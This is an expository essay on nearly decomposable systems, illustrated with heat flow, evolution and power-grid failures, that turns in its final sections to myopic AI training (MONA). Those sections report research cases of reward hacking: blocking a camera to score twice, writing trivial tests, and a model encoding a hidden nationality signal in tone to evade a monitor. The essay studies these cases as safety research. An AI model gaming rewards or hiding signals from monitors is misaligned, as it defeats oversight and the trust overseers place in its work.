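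A small d does not guarantee a correct equilibrium either. Michel and Siegle give a three-state chain where d is 0.344 and the error in the predicted equilibrium is 0.351, slightly more than d. Changing only how the reduced model spreads probability over two merged states makes the predicted equilibrium exactly right, although d falls only to 0.25.

The discrepancy can be much larger when the links are weak. Suppose a process moves from module A to module B with probability 0.001 per step and returns with probability 0.002. In the long run, it spends two thirds of its time in A. An analyst who mistakenly puts both probabilities at 0.002 predicts half. The mistake makes d only 0.002 and has little effect at first, but the total error in the long-run distribution is a third.

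In *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain*, a thesis from the same university, Sonnentag (2025) asked whether a nearly decomposable chain allows a better bound. He constructed one for which a version of the general bound holds with equality at every step, so near decomposability alone does not guarantee an improvement. He leaves open the possibility that stricter conditions could give a better bound. His example has little bearing on the Simon–Ando approximation, however. It has three states, and the process starts in one module and never uses the weak link out of the other. He also reduced the chain to a single state by the Arnoldi iteration, which builds a small model from successive distributions of the system instead of from its modules. The resulting model predicts zero probability everywhere after the first step.

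### Many links, slow modules and shared sectors

Adding rooms to the two-room building can remove its separation of speeds, even if no wall becomes thinner. Suppose each cubicle in N identical rooms exchanges heat at a rate of 0.01 with its counterpart in every other room. Differences between rooms then fade at a rate of 0.01N, while differences within rooms still take the same time to fade. The table uses the 10 per cent tolerance.

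| Rooms | Slow rate per hour | Fast rate ÷ slow rate | Hours until rooms settle | Hours until walls matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 100 | 1.15 | 5.27 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 22 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 20 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.15 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.05 |

With 200 rooms, the slow rate equals the fast one, and the rooms no longer act as modules in any useful sense. But with only ten rooms, there is already no period in which the rooms have settled and exchange through the walls is still negligible. The largest entry between rooms is 0.01 in every case, so an ε that limits only single entries does not reflect the change. The total matters more, and with 200 rooms each cubicle's links to other rooms add up to 1.99, about twice its link to the cubicle beside it.

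Adding modules does not by itself shorten the time for which they can be treated as separate. If the rooms are in a row and exchange heat only with their immediate neighbours, no temperature difference between rooms fades faster than 0.04 per hour, however long the row. Simon's observation that most employees communicate with only a few people is important to his claim about firms, because a department with one weak link to each of a hundred others may depend heavily on the rest of the firm.

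Separation can also fail because the modules themselves settle slowly. For example, each of the two rooms could be a row of m cubicles, with a rate of 1 per hour across every partition and 0.01 through the wall to the facing cubicle. In a long row, heat has to cross many cubicles to get from one end to the other. The slowest temperature difference inside a room fades at a rate of 2(1 − cos(π/m)) per hour, which is 2 for two cubicles, 0.38 for five, and 0.019 for 23. With 23 cubicles, this is slower than the 0.02 per hour at which the difference between the rooms fades, even though each partition passes heat a hundred times as readily as the wall.

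At the 10 per cent tolerance, five cubicles in a row are already too many. Cutting the long rooms into shorter modules would put the new boundaries at partitions with a rate of 1, so the new modules would be strongly coupled. No division of this building gives modules that both settle quickly and are weakly coupled.

Modules are also harder to treat as separate when one part interacts with nearly all the others, as household consumption does in Simon's exception. A corridor can have the same effect in the building. If every cubicle in two rooms exchanges heat with the corridor at 0.5 per hour, the temperature gap between the rooms halves in about 1.3 hours, compared with 35 hours through the wall alone. The direct link between the rooms is still weak, but heat passes between them faster through the corridor.

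If a thermostat holds the corridor at a fixed temperature, the rooms cannot affect each other through it. An analyst can again treat them as separate, provided the calculation includes the corridor's temperature. Ando and Fisher's theorem covers the similar case in which the shared sector strongly affects the others but they hardly affect it. Consumption does not fit this case well because it also depends strongly on the other sectors, which pay the incomes that households spend.

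### Mutation and recombination

Evolution is a harder test than heat flow because nobody designed the modules. Shpak and colleagues represented a genotype as a string of n positions with two possible variants at each, and formed modules from genotypes within a few mutations of a chosen centre, such as a fitness peak. Their condition for Simon–Ando behaviour generally holds if the mutation rate per position is far below 1/n, so that most offspring carry no mutation. Most models of sequence evolution use a rate of around 1/n, at which the approximation is unlikely to be close.

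Shpak and colleagues' condition compares how much of a module's offspring stays in the module with how much leaves. A module can meet this condition just because very little in it changes. Over a single second, for example, nearly all the heat in the two-room building stays where it is, so any grouping of the four cubicles would meet the condition, even one that put A1 with B2. Shpak and colleagues acknowledge that when mutation is rare enough to have this effect, each module also approaches its own equilibrium very slowly.

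The problem is clearest on a landscape where all genotypes are equally fit, which meets their condition for many different divisions. With five positions and a mutation rate of μ, the slowest modes fade at 2μ per generation and the next slowest at 4μ. Lowering μ slows both by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2. In a numerical test of this landscape, Shpak and colleagues divided the genotypes into two modules and found a mean-square error of about 0.08 in the predicted final distribution, which lower mutation rates did not reduce.

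The results were much better with two equally high peaks surrounded by less fit genotypes. The error was around 0.01 at a mutation rate of 0.01 and around 0.00001 at a rate of 0.001. Selection gathers the population around each peak at a speed that does not depend on the mutation rate, while movement between the peaks requires mutations, so in this case lowering the mutation rate separates the two speeds.

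The modules must also have similar average fitness. If one peak were much higher than another, descendants of the population around it could spread over the whole landscape before the population around the lower peak had settled.

Recombination weakens the modules directly. With free recombination, an offspring inherits each position from either parent with equal probability. Suppose a module consists of all genotypes with a particular pattern at certain positions, and the parents differ at d of them. The offspring keeps one parent's pattern with probability (1/2)^d, which is 1/8 when d = 3. Leaving the module is then about as common as staying in it, so the condition fails.

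Shpak and colleagues consider separation unlikely even when chromosomes cross at only one point, unless recombination is rare. They leave open what happens if individuals mate mostly within their own module, which could keep coupling between modules low.

### Thresholds and changing links

Recombination also violates the theorem's assumption of linearity, because the number of offspring of a given type depends on pairs of parents and therefore on products of frequencies. Shpak and colleagues dealt with this by studying small departures from a local equilibrium, where a linear equation is a good approximation. They used the method mainly to rule systems out, because a system that lacks separate fast and slow dynamics near a local equilibrium will not have them over its whole range. Finding them near the equilibrium is less conclusive, since the system may not have them further away.

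Treating modules as separate is less reliable when one of them has a threshold. Suppose a heater in room A switches on when the room cools to 22 degrees. The slow leak cools the room to that temperature after about 46 hours, but someone who analysed room A alone would expect the heater never to start. If room B had begun at 19 degrees instead of 15, both rooms would have approached 22 degrees from opposite sides without reaching it, and the heater would have stayed off. A modest difference in a weakly linked module can therefore determine whether a large change happens. The forecast-error formula cannot describe the temperature after the heater starts.

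The links between modules can also change over time. Suppose that opening a door between the two rooms lets heat pass between facing cubicles at a rate of 1 per hour. An hour with the door open closes about 87 per cent of the temperature gap. If the door is open for one hour in every hundred, it transfers as much heat over that period as the wall does, so the average coupling doubles. Someone who measured the coupling at a random moment would almost certainly find the door shut and estimate ε at half its effective value.

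The theorem has at least one extension beyond linear systems. In 1962, Fisher and Ando noted that, strictly speaking, their theorems were known to hold only for linear relations, but that the main results had since been shown for an important class of nonlinear ones. Fisher (1963) published that work in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*. He restated Solow and Samuelson's model of balanced growth in terms of prices and allowed for production systems that split completely or almost completely into separate parts. His results for the long-run behaviour of prices were similar to those of the linear theorems.

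Constant returns to scale means that doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output. If all input prices double, the cost of each unit of output also doubles. Fisher's model therefore resembles a linear system in that doubling every starting value doubles every later value. But the effects of separate price changes need not add up, as they would in a linear system. A system with a heater that switches on at 22 degrees lacks the doubling property, because doubling every starting temperature would keep the heater off.

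## Why slow effects between modules go unnoticed

The slow cooling of room A is easy to miss, but it does limited harm because it stops once the rooms are equally warm. Other slow effects can accumulate or grow, although weak coupling alone does not cause this.

### Gaps, stocks and growing modes

The building in Simon's essay starts with temperature differences between its rooms, and nothing adds to them afterwards. In the two-room version, room A can therefore cool by at most 5 degrees in total. The theorem alone does not show that slow effects pile up, which happens only if something keeps adding to them.

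Suppose all four cubicles start at 20 degrees and a heater in A1 supplies enough heat to warm room A by 0.1 degrees an hour. No heat escapes through the outside walls, so the building's average temperature rises by 0.05 degrees an hour while the heater runs, or 7.5 degrees after 150 hours. The average has an eigenvalue of zero, so a rise in it does not decay. It behaves like a stock, a quantity that keeps whatever flows into it.

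The heater also widens the temperature gap between the rooms by 0.1 degrees an hour. The wall closes the gap at a rate of 0.02 per hour, so the gap stops growing at 0.1 ÷ 0.02 = 5 degrees. Inside room A, the heater widens the difference between A1 and A2 by 0.2 degrees an hour, but the partition closes it at a rate of 2 per hour, so this difference stops growing at about 0.1 degrees. In general, a steady input *u* to a mode that fades at rate *r* builds up to *u/r*. The same heater therefore leaves a difference fifty times larger between the rooms than inside room A.

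A difference grows only if feedback reinforces it. Heat flow alone shrinks a temperature difference, because heat moves from warmer to cooler. But suppose a faulty controller heats the warmer of two rooms and cools the other, widening the gap by 0.03 degrees an hour for each degree of difference. Heat flow through the wall still narrows the gap by 0.02 degrees an hour for each degree, so the gap grows by 1% an hour and doubles about every 69 hours.

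Feedback of that strength, applied to the two cubicles of one room, would have no visible effect, because differences there fade at 2 per hour. Slow modes fade so much more slowly that a weak feedback is enough to make them grow instead. A nearly decomposable system may or may not contain such a feedback or a steady input.

### Observers on three-hour shifts

Suppose observers take turns watching room A in the original two-room building, with room A at an average of 25 degrees and room B at 15. Each observer works a three-hour shift, records the room's average temperature on arrival as a new baseline, and before leaving reports any change of more than 0.5 degrees from it.

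During the first shift, the room cools by 0.29 degrees, which is too little to report. The room cools less in each later shift, down to 0.015 degrees in the fiftieth. No one files a report, although by then the room has cooled by 4.75 degrees in total.

An observer who compares each reading with a fixed reference of 25 degrees, using the same thermometers and threshold as before, reports a change after 5.3 hours, during the second shift. This holds even if a different person works each shift, as long as everyone uses the same reference.

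If the baseline is reset every three hours, a steady drift slower than 0.17 degrees an hour goes unnoticed, however long it lasts. Longer shifts can reveal the drift, but the length required grows as the room cools. A shift starting at hour 0 must last 5.3 hours, and one starting at hour 50 must last almost 16. No shift starting after hour 115 is long enough, because less than half a degree of cooling remains.

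The table applies the same rules to the steady heater and the faulty controller. For the heater, the observers watch the building's average temperature, and the fixed reference is 20 degrees. For the faulty controller, they watch room A, which starts 0.1 degrees above the building average. That average stays at 20 degrees and is the fixed reference.

| Slow effect | Distance from reference after 50 shifts | Largest change in one of those shifts | First report with new baselines | First report with a fixed reference |
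|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A cools towards room B | 4.75 | 0.29 | never | 2nd shift |
| A heater warms the building | 7.50 | 0.15 | never | 4th shift |
| A faulty controller drives room A from the average | 0.45 | 0.01 | 172nd shift | 54th shift |

After fifty shifts, the growing mode looks the least worrying of these effects. Observers who take new baselines eventually report it, but by then room A is more than 17 degrees above the average. Observers who use the fixed reference report it about two weeks earlier. Even so, a growing mode's early size is a poor guide to the danger, and observers learn more from whether a mode is shrinking or growing.

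These thermometers are perfect, and the observers miss the change only because they discard the old baseline. With real instruments, noise can also hide it. If each reading varies at random by about a degree, a reading of 24.5 is weak evidence of cooling, even to an observer who remembers that the room started at 25. An average of 100 independent readings varies only a tenth as much, so a long record can reveal a drift too small to detect from one reading.

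Some changes don't show up in the record from one module, even if it is long and precise. A steady 24 degrees in room A is unremarkable, and so is a steady 16 in room B. Only comparing the two shows that heat must be crossing the wall. If both rooms also warm and cool by several degrees over the day, the readings have to be taken at the same time, or the comparison will mostly reflect the time of day.

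### Six minutes of lost time

Accumulation and growth are well documented in electricity grids. All the generators on a synchronous grid, such as the one covering most of continental Europe, turn in step and produce alternating current at the same average frequency, nominally 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). When consumption exceeds production, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency drops.

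Many oven clocks and clock radios keep time by counting these cycles. Grid operators keep a similar count, called grid time. Swissgrid's *Frequency* explains that fifty cycles make one second of grid time, and that operators compare the total with coordinated universal time (UTC), which is based on atomic clocks. Grid time is a stock, because every past shortage or surplus of energy stays in the count until an opposite one cancels it.

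According to ENTSO-E's *Continuing frequency deviation in the Continental European Power System* (2018), a statement from the association of European grid operators, the grid frequency in continental Europe averaged around 49.996 Hz from mid-January to 6 March 2018, and mains-driven clocks fell almost six minutes behind. The two figures agree, since a shortfall of 0.004 Hz from the standard 50 Hz makes a clock lose 6.9 seconds a day, or about 5.8 minutes over fifty days.

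The missing energy came to 113 gigawatt-hours over fifty days, an average of about 94 megawatts. That is small for a grid that keeps 3,000 megawatts in reserve against sudden losses.

ENTSO-E traced the shortage to the control area of Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro, and specifically to Kosovo and Serbia, where a political dispute had affected how the grid was run. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU TSOs measures kick off amid fresh frequency deviations* reports that Serbia's grid operator accused Kosovo's of continually drawing electricity it had not contracted for. Kosovo's operator blamed consumption in northern Kosovo, where about 40,000 Serbs refused to pay their power bills to the Kosovo authorities.

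A person who watched only the frequency could hardly have noticed an average shift of 0.004 Hz among the larger daily swings. Every day, generators change their output at the turn of the hour, when new market schedules begin, and the frequency can swing by up to 0.2 Hz within 15 to 20 minutes. In grid time, the upward and downward swings largely cancel, while the small shift adds up day after day.

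The operators did notice, however. Swissgrid and the German operator Amprion monitor the frequency for the whole continental grid, and Swissgrid published the growing time deviation on its website. The usual response to a lag of more than 20 seconds is to raise the target frequency to 50.010 Hz, which recovers about 17 seconds a day. Recovering six minutes would take three weeks at that rate, and in March ENTSO-E was still asking who would supply the extra energy needed. The 2018 deviation is therefore good evidence that a fixed reference can reveal a very small effect, but the delay in correcting the deviation had little to do with detection.

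An ENTSO-E spokeswoman told Fortune (2018) that the deviation had stopped around 6 March, after Kosovo agreed to end it. ENTSO-E's *Frequency deviations in Continental Europe* (2018), published later that year, lists a 3 April announcement that operators had restored normal conditions and a 9 July announcement that the deviations had started again. It also dates the original problem to late 2017 instead of mid-January.

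### Four frozen measurements

In January 2019, a larger deviation on the same grid did go unnoticed for most of a day. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), a telecommunication line between a substation in Austria and one in Germany failed at 13:25 on 9 January. The control centre of the German operator TenneT stopped receiving new measurements from four cross-border lines, and its automatic controller kept using the last values it had. The resulting error in the calculated balance reached 1,000 megawatts.

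The grid frequency fell slowly, to an average of 0.03 Hz below normal. The procedure for long-lasting deviations had no criterion for deviations smaller than 0.05 Hz. Amprion noticed the problem at about 10:00 the next morning, more than twenty hours after it began. By then the lag in grid time had grown from 14 seconds to 43.

Finding the source took almost another day. Each operator calculates a control error, which is the difference between its area's actual and scheduled power exchange with its neighbours, adjusted for frequency. TenneT's control error looked normal. The sum of the control errors across the whole grid was positive, which should have meant a high frequency, but the frequency was low. The coordinators concluded that at least one operator was using wrong data, but they could not tell which. TenneT found the fault at 09:37 on 11 January by comparing the controller's inputs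 with measurements taken elsewhere on the same lines.

Meanwhile, the deviation had worsened an ordinary disturbance, the usual evening dip in frequency at the turn of the hour. When the two coincided at 21:02 on 10 January, the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. The French operator's automatic system cut about 1.7 gigawatts of industrial demand.

ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) describes two alarms that operators have since introduced, both based on grid time. The first goes off if grid time shifts by more than 6 seconds in four hours. Like the observers on shifts, it compares the present only with the recent past. A steady deviation of 0.03 Hz would trigger it in under three hours, but a deviation of 0.004 Hz like the one in 2018 never would, because clocks would lose only 1.2 seconds in four hours. The second goes off when grid time differs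 from UTC by more than 60 seconds. Without correction, a deviation like that of 2018 would reach this limit in about nine days.

### Regions that swing against each other

On a power grid, a growing effect can be an oscillation. Generators in the same region usually have strong lines between them and tend to swing together, which engineers call slow coherency. The lines between regions are often long and weak, and whole regions can swing against each other at a lower frequency, in what are called inter-area oscillations.

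A four-generator example in Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, closely resembles the two rooms. In its slowest mode, at 0.51 Hz, generators 1 and 2 swing in one direction while generators 3 and 4 swing in the other, the same pattern of signs as in the slow mode of the two-room building. The other two modes are at about 1.2 Hz.

In a power grid, the speeds within and between regions differ far less than in the building, where the fast rate is a hundred times the slow one. The Energy Policy Research Group in Cambridge (EPRG, 2026) compares the interaction between generators to springs. The frequency of weights on springs depends on the square root of the stiffness, so links a hundred times weaker make the swings only ten times slower. A grid therefore fits the Simon–Ando picture loosely, even where the regions are clear modules.

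Damping, which engineers express as a percentage, measures how quickly a swing dies away. At 10 per cent, a swing loses nearly half its size each cycle, and at 3 per cent it loses about a sixth. At zero it stays the same size, and with negative damping it grows.

In western North America, generators in Canada and the Pacific Northwest can swing against those in southern California and the desert Southwest. WECC (2013), the region's reliability council, explains that these oscillations can lose their damping when lines carry a lot of power or equipment fails. On 10 August 1996, lines were heavily loaded and equipment failed. Hauer and Dagle (1999), in *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events*, give estimates of how the north–south oscillation changed during that day.

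| Time | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:52 | Operators switch in a braking resistor | 0.285 | 8.4% |
| 14:52 | The John Day–Marion line trips | 0.264 | 3.7% |
| 15:42 | The Keeler–Allston line trips | 0.264 | 3.5% |
| 15:47 | Large oscillations begin | 0.238 | −3.1% |
| 15:48 | The oscillations end as the grid splits | 0.216 | −6.3% |

In the morning, each swing lost about 40 per cent of its size per cycle. By 15:42 the loss was only about 20 per cent, and the damping ratio was below the 4 per cent that engineers in the region regarded as dangerous. The frequency of the mode recovered after the first of these line failures but not after the second.

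Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, describe the final minutes before the outage. The Keeler–Allston line, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and failed. Its power shifted to other lines, pushing some past their limits. Five minutes later, faulty protection equipment began shutting down thirteen generating units at the McNary dam one after another, and the power flowing between north and south started to oscillate.

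For up to 40 seconds, the oscillations neither grew nor faded noticeably. Automatic controls then raised output at other dams to replace the lost generation, which put more stress on the remaining lines. The damping fell to −2.66 per cent and finally to −7.62 per cent, a level that makes each swing about 60 per cent larger than the one before. The main connection between Oregon and California separated about 75 seconds after the McNary units began to fail. The grid broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

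Damping had been declining for hours before the last 75 seconds, which were too short for a careful diagnosis. Hauer and Dagle found signs of the decline in data that the Bonneville Power Administration, the main transmission operator in the Pacific Northwest, had recorded at its control centre. They estimate that better tools, which existed as prototypes but had not been installed, could have warned operators about six minutes before the McNary failures.

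The signs were harder to read at the time than they look in the table. Meters don't show damping, so an analyst has to estimate it from how small swings die away among other variations in power. Hauer and Dagle concede that what an operator could see by eye was not definite enough to justify emergency action under the policies of the day. The paper's estimate of the warning time was made in hindsight, and Hauer was an early advocate of the type of wide-area measurement the paper recommends.

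An operator with a clear view of one region would still have missed part of the pattern, because a swing recorded in Oregon does not show which other regions move with it and which move the opposite way. To find that out, engineers need synchronized measurements from many places, and Trudnowski reports that the western grid had no system for this in 1996. Engineers knew that the grid had two north–south modes, but mostly misjudged which was the bigger threat. They have since mapped both in detail, along with an east–west mode that nobody knew about in 1996.

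The engineers' models also failed to show the danger. When Kosterev and colleagues simulated the event with the region's standard data, which individual utilities had supplied, the oscillations died away. The simulation matched the recordings only after they improved how it represented the direct-current link to California, several automatic controls, and customers' demand. For about a decade, similar models had indicated a serious risk from a different oscillation, near 0.7 Hz, and understated the threat from the north–south mode. Hauer and Dagle write that most of the region's engineers were watching for the wrong problem on the day of the blackout.

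According to Hauer and Dagle, technical groups had told the reliability council in earlier years about every technical problem it identified after the blackout. The council lost its "collective memory" of those reports as its member utilities cut their planning staff. This is an institutional version of the observers on shifts, although the evidence is two engineers' judgement rather than a measured comparison with a council that kept its staff.

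The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also followed an inter-area oscillation, but it was a different kind of failure. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports, from the official investigation's first findings, that there were two episodes of oscillation in the half-hour before it. One, at 0.63 Hz, was mainly local. The other, at 0.21 Hz, belonged to a known mode in which the eastern, central and western parts of the continental grid swing against each other. Operators responded by reducing exports from Spain to France, connecting more lines in southern Spain, and changing the operation of a direct-current link between the two countries.

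ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) concludes that these measures damped the oscillations. They also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. Voltage control was weak because many renewable plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional generators gave too little support, and operators had to switch voltage-reducing equipment by hand. Starting at 12:32:57, generators in Spain disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose, and within 24 seconds the peninsula had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco. The panel found no single cause and described the event as the first blackout of its kind in Europe to result from excessive voltage. The operators had noticed and stopped the slow oscillation between regions, but the failure that followed spread within seconds.

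## The argument that short-horizon workers need a persistent agent

The observers on three-hour shifts missed the cooling of room A because each started from a new baseline and reported on a single shift. Some AI safety researchers want to train AI systems with a similarly short horizon, so that nothing that happens after the present step of work affects their reward. This is called myopic training. A system trained this way has less reason to plan for later events, and so less reason to carry out a harmful plan that takes many steps. It also has less reason to prevent slow damage to the rest of a project.

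### Rewards that stop after one step

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards. At step i, it favours the action with the highest expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + …

up to the end of the task. Here r(i) is the reward at step i, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards. An action that earns nothing now can still pay if it leads to high rewards afterwards.

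The later terms produce long plans, but also multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-action hacks from multi-step hacks, which require at least two actions, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a camera and later collect a reward that the camera would have prevented.

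The method they developed at Google DeepMind, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), drops the later terms. At step i, the agent maximizes only

immediate reward(i) + approval(i).

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person or another AI model. Any foresight therefore comes from the overseer, and the later reward made possible by blocking a camera no longer reinforces blocking it.

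The overseer does not have to recognize the sabotage. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the method's developers, said the first steps of a hack usually look odd for the task, so an overseer tends to rate them below ordinary work. But the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, because that would reintroduce the later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method in three environments. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward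 and wrote better code.

This result depended partly on the grader. Lindner told Filan that the language model rating the tests had instructions to judge correctness but probably also gave thorough tests higher ratings. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Myopic training with such a reward would neither encourage nor discourage trivial tests.

Another environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the first box falling in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera, but agents that looked only one step ahead did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5 per cent and MONA with 0.0 per cent. The MONA agent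 did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

Those MONA runs used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. When Heath replaced it with approval learned from examples, the best run still showed no hacking but completed the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original work, so too little training may explain much of the shortfall.

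### Earlier proposals and Ngo's objection

Researchers had proposed replacing later rewards with an overseer's judgement long before MONA. Farquhar and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose the action an overseer would rate most highly after careful thought. Christiano expected their errors to be milder than those of an agent that pursues a goal. For example, a careless overseer might get a listless agent, but probably not one that worked hard towards the wrong goal.

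In 2020, Richard Ngo objected that an overseer has to imagine the future to rate an action, and can imagine it wrongly. In Ngo's example, as Filan recalls it, an AI writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and foresees that the book will sell well, but doesn't realize that it will do so as propaganda for AI. The overseer approves, so training rewards the first step of a long harmful plan. Lindner conceded that such behaviour would score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to discover it because each step towards it would have to look at least as good as honest work.

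Filan also points out that MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning if the approval equalled the expected total of later rewards. The method is safer only because the overseer's estimate differs from that total. The estimate leaves out rewards that the overseer did not foresee, including those from hacks. It also leaves out unforeseen harms, and slow effects between modules are easy to overlook.

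Ought (2022), a research organization, argued for supervising an AI system's process, meaning the steps of its reasoning, instead of its outcomes. It reasoned that outcomes are often unavailable for long tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, and that a capable system may learn to game any measure of them.

Holden Karnofsky later described a version of process-based supervision in which training never rewards an action for its real consequences. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, agreed that this avoids reinforcing attempts to gain power, but expected the resulting systems to accomplish much less. He also doubted that they would think short-sightedly, because an agent that has to predict an auditor's opinion benefits from predicting the future, which the auditor cares about, and may develop preferences about that future.

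### Three horizons

"Short-horizon" can refer to how long a worker operates, how far back it can read, or how far ahead its reward reaches. These vary independently, as the table shows.

| Worker | Operates for | Can read back to | Reward reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift observer with a new baseline | One shift | The start of the shift | The end of the shift |
| Shift observer with a fixed reference | One shift | One number from the first day | The end of the shift |
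| AI coding session with the full project history | One session | The start of the project | The end of the session |
| MONA agent | Many steps | Whatever its designers show it | The present step |
| Persistent agent | Many sessions | The first session | A goal that spans the sessions |

Myopic training limits only the last of these. A MONA agent can work on a task for a long time and follow a plan that its overseer likes, and the method doesn't prevent it from reading a long record. An AI model that is restarted each morning runs only briefly, but its training may have rewarded it for results that came many steps later.

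Human workers are a poor model for an agent whose reward stops after one step. Byrnes notes that even a lazy or short-sighted employee knows that they will meet with the boss next week and that somebody may answer an email. He suggests picturing a myopic agent as someone who believes, before sending each email, that the world is about to end and that only the boss's opinion of that email will count.

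### The five premises

The theorem about modules and the debate about myopic training can be combined into an argument that teams of short-horizon workers need a persistent agent. This argument is a reconstruction, since Ando and Simon proved a result about systems of variables, and Farquhar and colleagues do not cite it.

1. The work is nearly decomposable.
2. A session that lasts long enough for one module to settle, but ends well before the long run, is sufficient for work on that module.
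3. In any one session, the effects on other modules are too small to notice.
4. Over many sessions, those effects add up to something that matters.
5. Only a persistent agent would track them.

A project staffed entirely by short-horizon workers will therefore suffer from slow effects that nobody prevents. If a long-lived AI system with long-range goals has to prevent them, the project again faces the risk that myopic training was meant to remove.

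### Weak links that a worker can exploit

Ought also relies on the first premise, that the work divides into modules. It says the main problem in building a process-based system is breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. Engineers could trust the James Webb Space Telescope before it opened in space because they understood its modules and how they fit together. But Ought warns that if designers start with meaningful parts and then tune them all to improve one overall score, people soon cannot understand any part in isolation. A persistent agent that pursued such a score could therefore strengthen the coupling between modules that it was supposed to monitor.

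The theorem also describes a passive system. Workers choose actions, which adds a term to its equation:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + u(t)

Small entries in A between modules limit how much of a given disturbance crosses from one module to another, but they don't limit u(t), the disturbances workers choose. Workers can also change A itself, for instance by propping open a door.

In the two-room building, a weak link is hard to exploit. To warm room B by 1 degree within a three-hour shift, a worker in room A would have to make room A about 34 degrees hotter at the start, which everyone would notice. But a weak link can limit the effect of information far less than it limits the effect of heat, because a slight hint may be enough to reverse a decision.

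Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this with loan applications. A language model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A hidden hint about nationality was therefore valuable.

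Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass the hint through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with doubt. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality. Changing only the nationality made performance drop sharply. An estimate of the coupling between the two steps based on counting mentions of nationality would have been near zero.

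Myopic training is a partial answer. The MONA model performed about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. It could have used the same link but was not rewarded for doing so. A nearly decomposable division of labour may therefore be more stable when no worker gains from what happens in another module.

That protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a further test, approval for each rewritten application depended on the decision that a frozen copy of a model made from it. The first model again learned to signal nationality through tone, although it was no longer cooperating with its later self. So the first premise holds only if designers check both how strong the links are and which of them training rewards.

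### Sessions that fit a module

The second premise requires a session length that may not exist. In the two-room building, a three-hour shift meets the requirement at a tolerance of 10 per cent, but no shift length meets it at 1 per cent.

Oversight also limits the length of a session. Farquhar and colleagues recommend that a step be short enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and safely shorter than the time an agent would need to do unacceptable harm. They expect this limit to be strict for systems much more capable than people. If the limit is shorter than the time a module takes to settle, each worker hands over a module that is still changing, and the next worker cannot tell old disturbances from new ones.

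Fisher and Ando distinguish a module's proportions from its level, and a module whose proportions have settled may still be at a level that does not suit the rest of the system. For example, a short session can be enough to make the parts of a program consistent with one another, but how much memory the whole program may use depends on the other programs on the machine.

With those limits, the second premise is reasonable for much ordinary work. A designer can test it by giving some workers longer sessions and checking whether their local results improve.

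### Small effects and long records

The third premise, that effects on other modules are too small to notice, holds for a worker that compares the end of a session only with its beginning, but not for one that can read earlier records. An AI that began its session by reading room A's full temperature log would notice the cooling as early as the observers with a fixed reference did.

Such a log helps only if it includes the right measurements and somebody can interpret them in time. Nobody interpreted the western grid's recordings in time in 1996. Reading the log also takes time, and a worker judged on finishing today's task has little reason to spend it.

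A worker may also notice a slow effect and still have no reason to stop adding to it, a separate problem that better records do not solve.

### A shortcut that pays in every session

Suppose the worker in each session of a long project can take a shortcut that saves 60 minutes in that session but adds 1 minute to every later one, perhaps because later workers have to work around untidy code. If every worker takes the shortcut, the earlier shortcuts add n − 1 minutes to session n.

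| Session | Burden from earlier shortcuts (minutes) | Net result for the session (minutes) | Running total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 saved | 60 saved |
| 31 | 30 | 30 saved | 1,395 saved |
| 61 | 60 | 0 | 1,830 saved |
| 91 | 90 | 30 lost | 1,365 saved |
| 121 | 120 | 60 lost | 0 |
| 181 | 180 | 120 lost | 5,430 lost |

The burden equals the saving in session 61. After that, every session takes longer than it would have without shortcuts, but the earlier savings keep the running total positive for another 59 sessions. After n sessions, total losses are n(n − 1)/2 minutes and total savings are 60n minutes, so the two are equal at n = 121. By session 181, the project is about 90 hours behind.

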